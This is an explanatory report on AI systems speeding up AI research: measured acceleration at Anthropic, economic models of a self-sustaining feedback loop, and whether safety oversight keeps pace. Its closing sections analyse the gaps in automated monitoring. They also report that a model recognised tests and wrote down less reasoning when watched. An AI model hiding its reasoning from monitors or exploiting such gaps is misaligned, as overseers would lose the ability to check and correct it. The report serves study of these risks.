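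Comparing developers is harder because a company with weak internal agents might keep up by copying methods that a competitor's agents helped to find. The comparison would then make agents look useless even though they had helped both companies.

### Anthropic's acceleration since October 2025

METR had access to some of this evidence while assessing Anthropic. It measured the 1.9-fold acceleration in the company's version of the ECI from October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the following year as in the previous two years.

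Most of this isn't in public data because several of the models are unreleased. The Indian Express reports that three of them finished training between July and October 2026. From the released models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single large jump in April and that the rate of progress was about the same before and after it. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

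The size of the acceleration is much less certain than its direction. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave speedup factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the factor was 1.4.

Anthropic's higher figure could partly reflect slow earlier progress. If a company had gained 10 points a year while the industry gained 15, matching the industry's pace would look like a 1.5-fold acceleration. METR thinks Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, or its scores may have understated that progress. Anthropic may also tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do.

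METR is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster, which removes one important alternative explanation. It saw figures for separate areas of training, including reinforcement learning, so it may have been able to check for the easy gains that Popst describes. But because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders can't tell how well METR ruled them out.

The timing fits internal use as the cause much better than it did in 2024, since agents became far more useful during 2025. The match still isn't perfect, because a model released in late 2025 came out of research done months earlier with weaker agents. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the late-2025 acceleration and that AI's contribution grew afterwards. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration as of October 2026.

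That guess implies a smaller effect than the headline figure. If Anthropic's progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before. AI would therefore be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2/1.2). METR would not be surprised by an overall acceleration as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. With the same 80 percent share, AI would be making progress about 1.2 times as fast in the low case and 2.1 times as fast in the high case.

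METR's team had not expected to find a large acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. METR thought that other inputs would have to grow remarkably for progress to speed up so much, because of diminishing returns and the dependence on compute, according to the German version of its report in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. This makes it less likely that METR's expectations biased its finding. But its staff disagreed among themselves, and the 80 percent is a judgement based on interviews, surveys and internal data, not an experimental result.

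### Whether AI has doubled Anthropic's pace

In its system cards, the technical reports it publishes with new models, Anthropic assesses whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. It compares the slope of its capability index before and after a certain point, then considers why the slope changed. Even a large enough increase in the slope does not meet the threshold if human research or extra compute caused it.

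Mythos Preview shows why the doubling has to be sustained. Anthropic had fitted a line through eight of its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6, with a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview came out two months after Opus 4.6 and scored about 5.8 points above that line, which put it five months ahead of the trend. Anthropic calculated that progress had become between 1.86 and 4.28 times as fast, depending on the method. But it attributed the gains it could identify to human efforts, and a slope that depends so heavily on one model can fall quickly with the next one. Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was only about 1 point above the old line. Opus 4.7 was also less capable than Mythos Preview, so it didn't show whether Anthropic's best models would keep improving at the faster rate.

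Later estimates were lower than most of that range, but they rose through the autumn. The September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.5 or more, and Anthropic did not consider the threshold met. The October card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher mainly because it includes newer internal models.

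Anthropic was less certain in private than in public about its August estimate that research was not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the Risk Report had a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

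The uncertainty is so wide that the difference between 1.97 and 2 has no scientific importance, but it can determine whether a company says it has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

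Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research by an amount that was hard to determine. In the same reply, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised a report with the company's own analysis. That report could be especially useful if it estimates what progress would have been without AI, which can't be estimated from the slope of the index.

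### Why release dates are weak evidence

More frequent model releases, such as Anthropic's launch of three Claude 5.5 models within a month in autumn 2026, don't by themselves show that progress is speeding up. The pace of progress is the number of releases in a given period multiplied by the average gain from each. A developer that releases four models a year, each 4 points better than the last, improves as fast as one that releases eight models a year with gains of 2 points each.

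OpenAI's o1 led the ECI in December 2024, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat it by about 2 points 104 days later. OpenAI's o3 added another 2.4 points 16 days after that. The second gap was shorter because two companies happened to finish their models at about the same time, not because AI research had become more than six times as fast in April 2025.

Many releases also aren't meant to advance the frontier. Claude Haiku 5.5, the third of the autumn models, is a cheap model for tasks such as classification and summarisation. CNA's *Anthropic launches third Claude 5.5 model, expanding AI lineup before planned IPO* reports that it costs 75 percent less than its predecessor. That is progress in efficiency, but the launch date is little evidence of how fast the best models are improving. Companies may also time releases in response to customers, competitors or investors, and hold back their best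 models for safety reasons.

The dates when models finish training would be better evidence because they don't depend on marketing, but several models could still be variants from one large training run. An outsider would need to know how much each model improved on the last before drawing any conclusion about pace.

### Slower gains on real research tasks

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and gave this as his first reason for asking the industry to slow down. The same month, the technology writer Ramez Naam agreed in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that AI was helping to improve itself, but he saw no sign yet that progress was accelerating. He read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as roughly flat.

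Naam later updated his analysis with data up to October. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he looked at the length of task that OpenAI's agents completed 80 percent of the time in the company's own work. That length had grown since June, but far more slowly than predicted by METR's trend or *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. He attributes the gap to the choice of benchmark tasks, which are much tidier than real work.

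This is a serious challenge to forecasts that treat a benchmark time horizon as the length of real task a company can delegate. METR shares some of the concern, since its finding about Anthropic applies only to well-specified tasks. But success rates on real work are also biased, because people choose which tasks to give an agent. Suppose researchers delegate only their 20 clearest four-hour tasks in January, and the agent completes 16. By July they trust it with 100 four-hour tasks, most of them messier, and it completes 80. The success rate is 80 percent both times, even though the agent has become much more useful.

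The bias could also run the other way if researchers learn which tasks agents are bad at and stop delegating them. Repeating a fixed set of real research tasks with each new model would avoid both problems.

Naam and METR also studied different companies. Naam uses little Anthropic data because Anthropic has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. It is quite possible that Anthropic's progress has sped up a lot while OpenAI's has not, or that both companies' models are improving quickly on tests and slowly on messy work. So far, there is only weak evidence that the industry as a whole has sped up further since 2025. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers suggests that it has, but Epoch AI's index has stayed close to its earlier trend.

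## What economic models say about the feedback loop

METR found that Anthropic's progress has become about twice as fast, but this doesn't show whether progress would keep speeding up if the company stopped adding staff and chips. Economists have tried to answer that question with growth models, which describe how discoveries depend on research effort and on earlier discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues estimate very roughly that the acceleration was not yet self-sustaining in 2026, but some plausible changes to their numbers reverse the result.

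### When ideas become harder to find

Their starting point is a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones. Applied to AI, and leaving out a constant, it says that

yearly growth rate of efficiency = *R*^λ / *A*^β.

Here *R* is research effort and *A* is algorithmic efficiency. The exponent λ describes how much adding effort helps, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly improvements become harder to find.

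Suppose both exponents are 1 and 100 researchers improve efficiency by 40 percent a year. Once efficiency has doubled, the same 100 researchers improve it by only 20 percent a year, and the company needs 200 to get back to 40 percent. Industries from farming to semiconductors have followed this pattern, with steady progress requiring more and more research.

The return to research, λ/β, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. If efficiency and effort have both grown steadily, it equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, so economists can estimate it from historical data.

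### Adding AI to the loop

In the Jones model, only people do research. Cunningham and colleagues add AI capability, which depends on algorithmic efficiency and training compute. Better algorithms produce more capable AI from the same compute, and that AI adds to research effort.

Suppose a 1 percent rise in efficiency leads, through better models, to an *e* percent rise in research effort. The growth rate then changes in proportion to *A*^(λ*e* − β). It rises as efficiency improves only if λ*e* is greater than β, which is the same as saying that (λ/β) × *e* is greater than 1. Splitting *e* into its two links gives the condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

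return to research × research effort's elasticity to capability × capability's elasticity to efficiency > 1.

The middle factor is how much more research a company gets done when its models improve. The last is how much better its models become when training becomes more efficient. If the product of the factors is exactly 1, each improvement generates just enough extra research to make up for the next one being harder. If the product is lower, progress eventually slows unless people or compute are added from outside the loop.

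Companies' use of AI could speed up development a great deal even if the feedback loop is below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. If outside inputs keep growing steadily and the elasticities stay constant, long-run progress is 1/(1 − product) times as fast as it would be without the loop. A product of 0.5 would double the rate of progress.

### A rough calibration

Cunningham and colleagues base the return to research on an estimate that pre-training efficiency triples every year. Research inputs have also roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1.

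The paper measures capability with the ECI. Across AI models, the relationship between training compute and scores gives an elasticity of about 6.5, so doubling training compute raises the index by 6.5 × ln 2, or about 4.5 points. The paper assumes that doubling efficiency has the same effect.

With these two values, the product exceeds 1 if each additional ECI point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had raised its research productivity by more than about 15 percent.

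Nobody has measured that effect directly, so Cunningham and colleagues use the median uplift of 4x from Anthropic's staff poll. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence of any uplift. An increase from 1x to 4x over 16 points is about 9 percent per point (ln(4)/16), which makes the product about 0.56. Even the match between uplift and points is approximate, because the poll asked about Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.8.

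An uplift of about 12x over the same 16 points would have been enough to reach 1. In October 2026, Anthropic employees rated themselves about 12 times as productive with the best internal model, but that model is probably more than 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the gap is 22 points, reaching 1 would require an uplift of about 30x.

The table shows how the product changes under other assumptions.

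| Assumption | Product |
|---|---|
| Baseline: 4x uplift over 16 points, return to research of 1 | 0.56 |
| True uplift is 2x | 0.28 |
| Return to research is 0.5 | 0.28 |
| Both of these | 0.14 |
| The 4x applies only to staff, who account for a third of research effort | 0.19 |
| Uplift reaches 1.5x after ten points and 4x after sixteen (last six points only) | 1.06 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold | 1.18 |

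The staff poll probably makes the baseline too high, because people overestimate their own gains and because their work is only one input to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If researchers' work has the same weight in research effort, making staff four times as productive raises total effort by only about 60 percent.

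However, the average over 16 points may hide a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues think each point probably adds more than it used to, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The example in the table shows this could put the most recent models above the threshold. But if the true uplift was 2x, and had reached only 1.2x after ten points, the product for the last six would still be 0.55.

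The tenfold figure in the last row comes from a newer estimate that covers all of AI development, not only pre-training. It doesn't fit the other numbers very well. Training compute has grown about 4.5-fold a year, so with an elasticity of 6.5, tenfold efficiency growth should have raised the ECI by about 25 points a year, but it actually rose by about 15. Threefold efficiency growth predicts 17. Keeping the tenfold figure and lowering the elasticity to match the actual rise gives a product of about 0.7.

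The middle factor can also be estimated from spending. If a company divides its budget sensibly, this factor equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers (inference), multiplied by a number for how well a more capable model replaces several copies of a weaker one. Older studies estimate that number at between 0.15 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, a company would have to spend more than half its research budget on inference to reach the threshold, and at 0.15 even the whole budget wouldn't be enough. Developers don't publish this share. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference grew 100-fold in the first half of 2026, so that share must have been at most 1 percent at the start.

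Both methods suggest that the loop was below the threshold, but neither is reliable enough to be conclusive. Two of the economists, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What could hold the loop back

The calibration treats each factor as constant, but any of them could fall if research runs short of something that AI can't supply.

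The most disputed bottleneck is experimental compute. Good researchers can partly make up for a shortage of chips by choosing better experiments or learning more from small ones. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well researchers can substitute for compute in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers in those years, so they looked at how strongly the companies shifted towards it.

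Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 between compute and researchers, meaning that when compute becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to staff, companies use about 26 percent more of it per employee. If the two can replace each other that easily, a chip shortage would not stop the loop. But larger models need larger experiments. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, the elasticity was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

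We can't tell from the data which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. Assuming the wrong ratio doesn't bias the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but changes in the true ratio could badly distort the estimate based on near-frontier experiments.

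Another concern is that better algorithms may depend on growing compute. An earlier study estimated that training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of this gain by removing improvements from a small model and measuring how much more compute it then needed. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a factor of 10, and others from the literature for less than another factor of 10.

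They attribute much of the remaining gap to scale. When they extrapolate to 2023 levels of compute, the improvements they reviewed multiply to about 3,360x. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that comes from the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, both of which help larger models more.

If much of the measured efficiency gain came from growing compute rather than research, the return to research is lower than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates from this work that efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. If researchers with fixed compute could raise efficiency only 1.5-fold a year, the return would be ln 1.5/ln 3, or 0.37, and the baseline product would fall from 0.56 to 0.21.

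That is probably too pessimistic. Developers expected to have more compute every year, so they had good reason to look for methods that work best in large models. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers with a fixed supply of chips, human or AI, would look for different methods, as academic groups do. Gundlach and colleagues also experimented only with models of at most 29 million parameters and left out everything developed since 2023, including reinforcement learning for reasoning models.

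There is less evidence on data. Some researchers think most of what is counted as algorithmic progress comes from better data. Filtering out bad text may help only once, but AI could design many of the practice tasks that developers now use in post-training. Others argue that better algorithms get more out of the same data, which would make a data shortage less serious.

The need for human judgement could also limit the loop, as the tests of agents on open-ended research suggest. In the model, this would lower the middle factor, since a better coding agent adds little when someone still has to choose the next experiment. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with people's ideas, but also another that found weaknesses in AI researchers' judgement and execution.

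Easy gains may also run out. Cunningham and colleagues describe an additional loop in which AI finds ways to run models with less compute, so a developer can run more research agents on the same chips. This could push progress past the threshold even if the main loop alone did not. But METR's NanoGPT test suggests that running more of the same agents soon adds very little.

### Narrow or temporary acceleration

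AI might become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at other work. An agent can quickly check whether new code trains a model faster, but whether a business strategy is good is harder to check. In one version of the model by Cunningham and colleagues, only "narrow" capabilities, such as optimising code, feed back into research. "Broad" capabilities, which most of the economy needs, may improve much more slowly.

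In that case, progress could speed up dramatically in software, mathematics and other fields where results are easy to check, while most customers noticed little change. Benchmarks would probably exaggerate the acceleration, because they also favour tasks that are easy to score. Narrow progress could still help other fields. For example, an agent that only optimises algorithms might find a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help where data is scarce.

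An acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose that training a model takes 100 units of compute, divided equally between two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI repeatedly halves the compute that process needs, the total falls from 100 to 75, then 62.5, then 56.25. The overall efficiency gain shrinks from 33 percent to 20 and then 11, even though AI improves that process by the same factor each time. Progress would speed up again only if AI became able to improve the other process.

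Some improvements also have a natural limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, research can at most double its speed on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI progress to come in spurts. Even if the product is above 1 today, it could fall below 1 later.

### If AI did all of the research

Other economists model a future in which AI has fully automated AI research. Doubling an algorithm's efficiency then lets a developer run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Because efficiency and research effort rise together, the only condition for progress to speed up is that the return to research exceeds 1. At a return of 1.2, doubling research effort produces 2.3 times as many AI researchers, more than enough for the next doubling. At 0.8, it produces only 1.7 times as many, and progress slows.

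In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) compared past improvements in AI software with the growth in the number of researchers. They concluded that the software had probably improved faster, so an AI company that had fully automated its R&D could make dramatic progress within months without more chips.

They considered two obstacles. Training a model from scratch takes months, and many experiments need a lot of compute. They reply that better algorithms have also made training and experiments more efficient, so both could keep getting faster. That helps only if developers don't use the savings to train larger models, which then need larger experiments. Whitfill and Wu could not settle this same question.

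Research can also be hard to divide among many workers. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises this problem for the conventional model, which uses historical growth rates to predict the effects of automating research. If an experiment depends on the result of the previous one, extra agents can't start it any earlier.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, raises the more basic objection that treating research effort as a single quantity implies enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates the share of research tasks that AI can do (capability) from how much of that work it does per unit of compute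 (efficiency).

To sustain the feedback loop, AI has to learn to do new tasks and need less compute per task, both at a fast enough rate. The remaining human work limits overall progress if AI only needs less compute, and the same compute has to cover more work if AI only learns new tasks.

Tadepalli estimates an efficiency return of 1.07, barely above the threshold, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Earlier estimates of the return to software research, which Tadepalli collects, range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models, with computer vision at about 1.2. Eth and Davidson's estimates run from 1 to 4. The evidence from past AI research is thus compatible with a return above or below the threshold.

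The capability return, at 3.45, looks much safer. Tadepalli derives it from METR's time horizons and the lengths of its test tasks. These imply that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that previously only people could do.

However, Anthropic's automation index suggests a slower pace. If work that Claude leads counts as automated, the share of work not yet automated fell from over 99 percent to 74 percent in six months, or by about a quarter. Tadepalli's numbers imply a fall of around 70 percent. With the slower rate, the same formula gives a capability return of only about 0.8. This comparison is crude because Anthropic may not yet use Claude for everything it can do, but it makes the capability condition seem less likely to hold.

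Both conditions held in 49 percent of simulations that varied all the inputs. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the simulations only reflect the spread of published estimates. The model also leaves out experimental compute, so there could be a shortage of chips for testing ideas even if both returns were well above 1.

### Adding revenue and hardware

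All of these calculations hold compute fixed, but AI also earns money that pays for chips and can help design better ones. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes such effects in a model where research in one sector raises productivity in others. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years, meaning that growth in the model becomes infinite. Since infinite growth is impossible in reality, the result is best understood as a very large acceleration that would continue until it met a limit outside the model.

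Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't change this result if task automation advances fast enough. But this is a big assumption, since the evidence on research agents doesn't show how soon they will be able to do the remaining tasks.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance of sustained acceleration from each loop alone at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for producing more chips. These estimates are judgements based on qualitative arguments, and they assume that AI has already automated the research.

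Revenue could also add to the feedback from today's partly automated research. In Cunningham and colleagues' model with the economy included, the effects of the loops add up. If the software loop contributes 0.56, the loops through revenue, compute and data need to contribute another 0.44 for the total to reach 1.

A very rough calculation suggests that counting revenue might raise the total feedback above 1. Developers' revenue has grown about threefold a year while the ECI has risen by about 15 points a year, or 7 percent more revenue per point. If spending on training compute follows revenue, multiplying this by the elasticity of 6.5 gives about 0.48, which brings the total to just over 1 when added to the 0.56. This probably overstates the effect of capability, because some of the revenue growth came from businesses catching up with what older models could already do. The money also takes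 one to two years to turn into better models. Still, the 0.56 alone may understate the whole feedback process.

### Crossing the threshold before progress speeds up

It might seem that a self-sustaining acceleration would at least be easy to notice. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, explains why it might not be. His model has a reproduction number, which works much like the one for an epidemic:

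reproduction number = share of the gain that reaches the next model × gain in research productivity / increase in difficulty.

Suppose a small improvement in AI could make research 3 percent more productive, that 60 percent of this gain survives testing and training to reach the next model, and that the next improvement is 1.5 percent harder to find. The reproduction number is then 0.6 × 3/1.5, or 1.2. This is above 1, so the effect of an improvement grows with each development cycle.

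Even then, it can grow by at most 20 percent per cycle, or 44 percent a year if a cycle takes six months. With a reproduction number of 1.05, it would grow by only about 10 percent a year, far too little to show up in the ECI given the uncertainty in models' scores. A developer could therefore cross the threshold and see nothing unusual in its capability trend for some time.

Rapid progress doesn't prove that the reproduction number has crossed the threshold of 1 either. In Burtsev's basic model, more staff and compute speed up research without changing that number. Feedback can also speed up progress while the number stays below 1. In one such scenario, it shortens the time to superhuman AI from 96 years to 74. Burtsev chose the inputs for illustration, so these figures are not forecasts.

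The reproduction number can fall below 1 again as improvements become harder to find, and a major breakthrough can raise it. It can also be higher for the industry than for any one company. If each of two companies has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own work, and an improvement at one adds 0.4 at the other, the combined number is 1.1. METR's study of Anthropic could therefore find a number below 1 even if the industry's number were above 1.

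### Where the models disagree and which data would help

In all of the models, AI's contribution has to outpace the growing difficulty of research for the feedback loop to accelerate progress. Much of the disagreement over whether this will happen comes from their different assumptions. Eth and Davidson start with AI that can do all of the research, while Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much today's AI adds to it. Both conclusions could be right, because the loop could be too weak now and become strong enough after full automation. Davidson and colleagues are more optimistic about acceleration partly because they let compute grow, while in Burtsev's model acceleration can stop when a line of research runs out.

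The models also differ in the values they use for quantities that developers could publish. The most important is probably how fast algorithmic efficiency has grown in recent frontier models. In Tadepalli's simulations, 85 percent of the runs in the fastest fifth for efficiency growth produced a self-sustaining acceleration, while none in the slowest fifth did. Outsiders have few reliable figures on the compute used to train models since 2024. Developers could release these figures and, ideally, measure efficiency at several model sizes to show how much of the gain depends on scale.

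Cunningham and colleagues also ask developers how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and inference for research agents, and how quickly spending on each is growing. These answers, combined with the efficiency figures, would give a much better estimate of the return to research.

A company could test whether experiments are a bottleneck by randomly giving some teams more researchers and others more compute. This would be expensive, so the economists suggest using AI labour instead of extra people or, more cheaply, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If managers expected 5 percent more progress from doubling researchers, 10 percent from doubling compute and 90 percent from doubling both, the two inputs would be strong complements, and adding AI researchers without more chips would speed progress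 only slightly.

The least certain link is how much research a more capable model adds. Cunningham and colleagues would like a randomised trial of this, and figures on the share of technical advances that AI produces. If a trial gave some teams a model five ECI points better than the others', those teams would have to do more than about 2.2 times as much research as the others for the loop to be self-sustaining, given the baseline values for the other two factors. Such a large difference should be much easier to detect than one of 15 percent, provided the company counts findings that improve its next model rather than lines of code.

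## Whether safety work and oversight keep pace

Faster AI research could be dangerous if safety work doesn't speed up with it. The argument is that using AI internally speeds up work on capabilities more than it helps with understanding models, testing them and reviewing what they do. Companies also use their newest models internally before outsiders can examine them. The risk would then grow even if each new model behaved no worse than the last.

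The evidence that capability work is speeding up is fairly good for Anthropic and weaker for other companies. METR found that progress on well-specified tasks at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

Safety work can fall behind capability research even if AI helps safety researchers a lot, because AI may help capability researchers more. Suppose a developer is twelve months of research away from a dangerous capability and also twelve months away from the safeguards it would need. If AI makes capability research 2 times as fast and safety research 1.5 times as fast, the capability arrives after six months and the safeguards after eight. Both come sooner, but the developer has a dangerous model without those safeguards for two months.

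### The fullest version of the argument

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the most complete recent statement of this concern. Its 22 authors include AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They define an intelligence explosion as AI compressing years of AI progress into months or less.

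They first estimate how large an automated workforce could be. OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10^13 tokens (fragments of text) a day. In one set of research tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, and they allow for a tenfold error in either direction. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models.

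Their estimate of speed uses the Jones model with AI doing all of the research. With average values from past AI research (λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01), the growth rate of software quality, *A*, rises in proportion to *A*^0.39. Each doubling of quality makes progress about 1.31 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 76 percent as long. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, after which progress is more than ten times as fast as today. At ten times today's pace, the newest models would be 30 months of present-day progress ahead of the model under review by the end of a three-month safety review.

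The paper offers this as a possibility and lists many reasons for doubt, most of which also apply to the other growth models. For example, the return to research may be below 1, and long training runs or shortages of compute or data could hold progress back. AI might also become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society more time.

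These doubts weaken the case for an explosion more than the case that oversight could fall behind. In the example of the missing safeguards, doubling the speed of capability research was enough for oversight to fall behind.

### What Anthropic's monitoring can catch

In their March paper on metrics, Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow the gap. Agents leave detailed logs, and a company can watch them continuously, which employees would be unlikely to accept for themselves. If agents take over routine work, researchers also have more time for oversight. But agents produce more work to check, as Anthropic's code reviewers found, and people who no longer do the work themselves may lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes.

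Anthropic published figures on its own oversight in September 2026. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, usually within seconds. It made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked one action in 47,000, or about 21,000 in total. A second system reads the records afterwards for problems that develop gradually or involve several agents. It flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person.

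The figures are good evidence of coverage, at least on that platform, but they don't show how many harmful actions got through. If the monitor blocked 21,000 forbidden actions in a month, it missed 4,000 if agents attempted 25,000, and 179,000 if they attempted 200,000. The published rate would be the same in both cases. Some of the blocked actions were probably harmless. Anthropic could learn more by having agents attempt harmless imitations of forbidden actions and reporting the share that the monitor stopped.

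The small number of cases that reach people is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that serious problems are rare or that automated reviewers dismiss cases a person would have worried about. Anthropic says individual agents seldom misbehave but warns that the consequences of a single decision could grow with automation, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026).

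Automated monitoring can grow with the number of agents. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its own monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference it monitors. A company that doubles its agents can double its monitors and keep that ratio the same, but it can't double the number of experienced people who judge the difficult cases nearly as quickly.

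Some weaknesses come from how a company organises its reviews. Researchers at the University of Oxford and the organisation SaferAI studied this with methods that engineers use to prevent accidents in aviation, nuclear power and chemical plants. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes several of the problems they found:

- When a company switches to a new model, the monitor keeps judging it by the old model's behaviour until someone updates the rules.
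- Human reviewers receive the agent's own explanation along with its code, and tend to accept it.
- Agents write many of the tests for later code, so a blind spot that agents share can end up in the tests that should catch it.

The researchers worked from public documents by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so the companies may have fixed some of these problems without announcing it. One problem in June was that Anthropic and OpenAI monitored internal coding agents only after the agents had acted, so a warning could arrive when the code was already in use. The check that Anthropic reported for August takes place before the agent acts.

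There is also direct evidence that a newer model can be harder to oversee. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra that the model's "monitorability" had decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol. Rodriguez reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that Astra recognised that it was in a test about half the time, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. This would be a problem even if people had done all the research behind Astra, but faster research leaves less time to solve it before the next model arrives.

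### How much research goes to safety

About 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in the week of July 13 to 20 went to safety work. The share was about 12 percent for research led by AI. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* reports that Anthropic considers these figures conservative, because when work helped safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work.

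Safety work gets 6 percent of all research compute but 12 percent of the compute used for AI-led research, which is evidence that safety researchers aren't slow to use agents. If AI-led research took 40 of every 100 units of research compute, safety work would get 4.8 of those 40 units and 6 of the whole 100, so AI would lead 80 percent of safety work as measured by compute. AI would lead 37 percent of capability work (35.2 of 94 units). The ratio between these two shares stays at about two to one whatever number replaces the 40.

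However, this comparison may be a poor measure of how much researchers depend on agents. A large training run that people launch uses a lot of compute but little labour, which lowers the AI-led share of capability work. The figures also cover only one week, so they can't show whether safety's share is rising or falling. If that share stayed constant, safety work would keep pace only if more capable models were no harder to make safe.

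OpenAI reported in a later update that the time its researchers spent on safety and alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended, rose by 77 percent from January to September 2026. This trend covers people's time, not compute. The increase was the largest in absolute terms of any major research area. It came from new hires and from researchers who moved from other work, and it accelerated after a serious incident in July. So safety work at OpenAI grew at least partly because managers responded to a failure.

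### Models that act before outsiders see them

Outsiders know little about what models do inside companies. Chan, Winter and colleagues say existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover the use of AI in AI research or don't specify what companies must report. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to assess and report catastrophic risks from internal use, but the Oxford and SaferAI researchers could not find a publicly named person or team responsible for doing so. They did find a named role that can approve a model for temporary use before an audit is finished, but none that can withdraw it.

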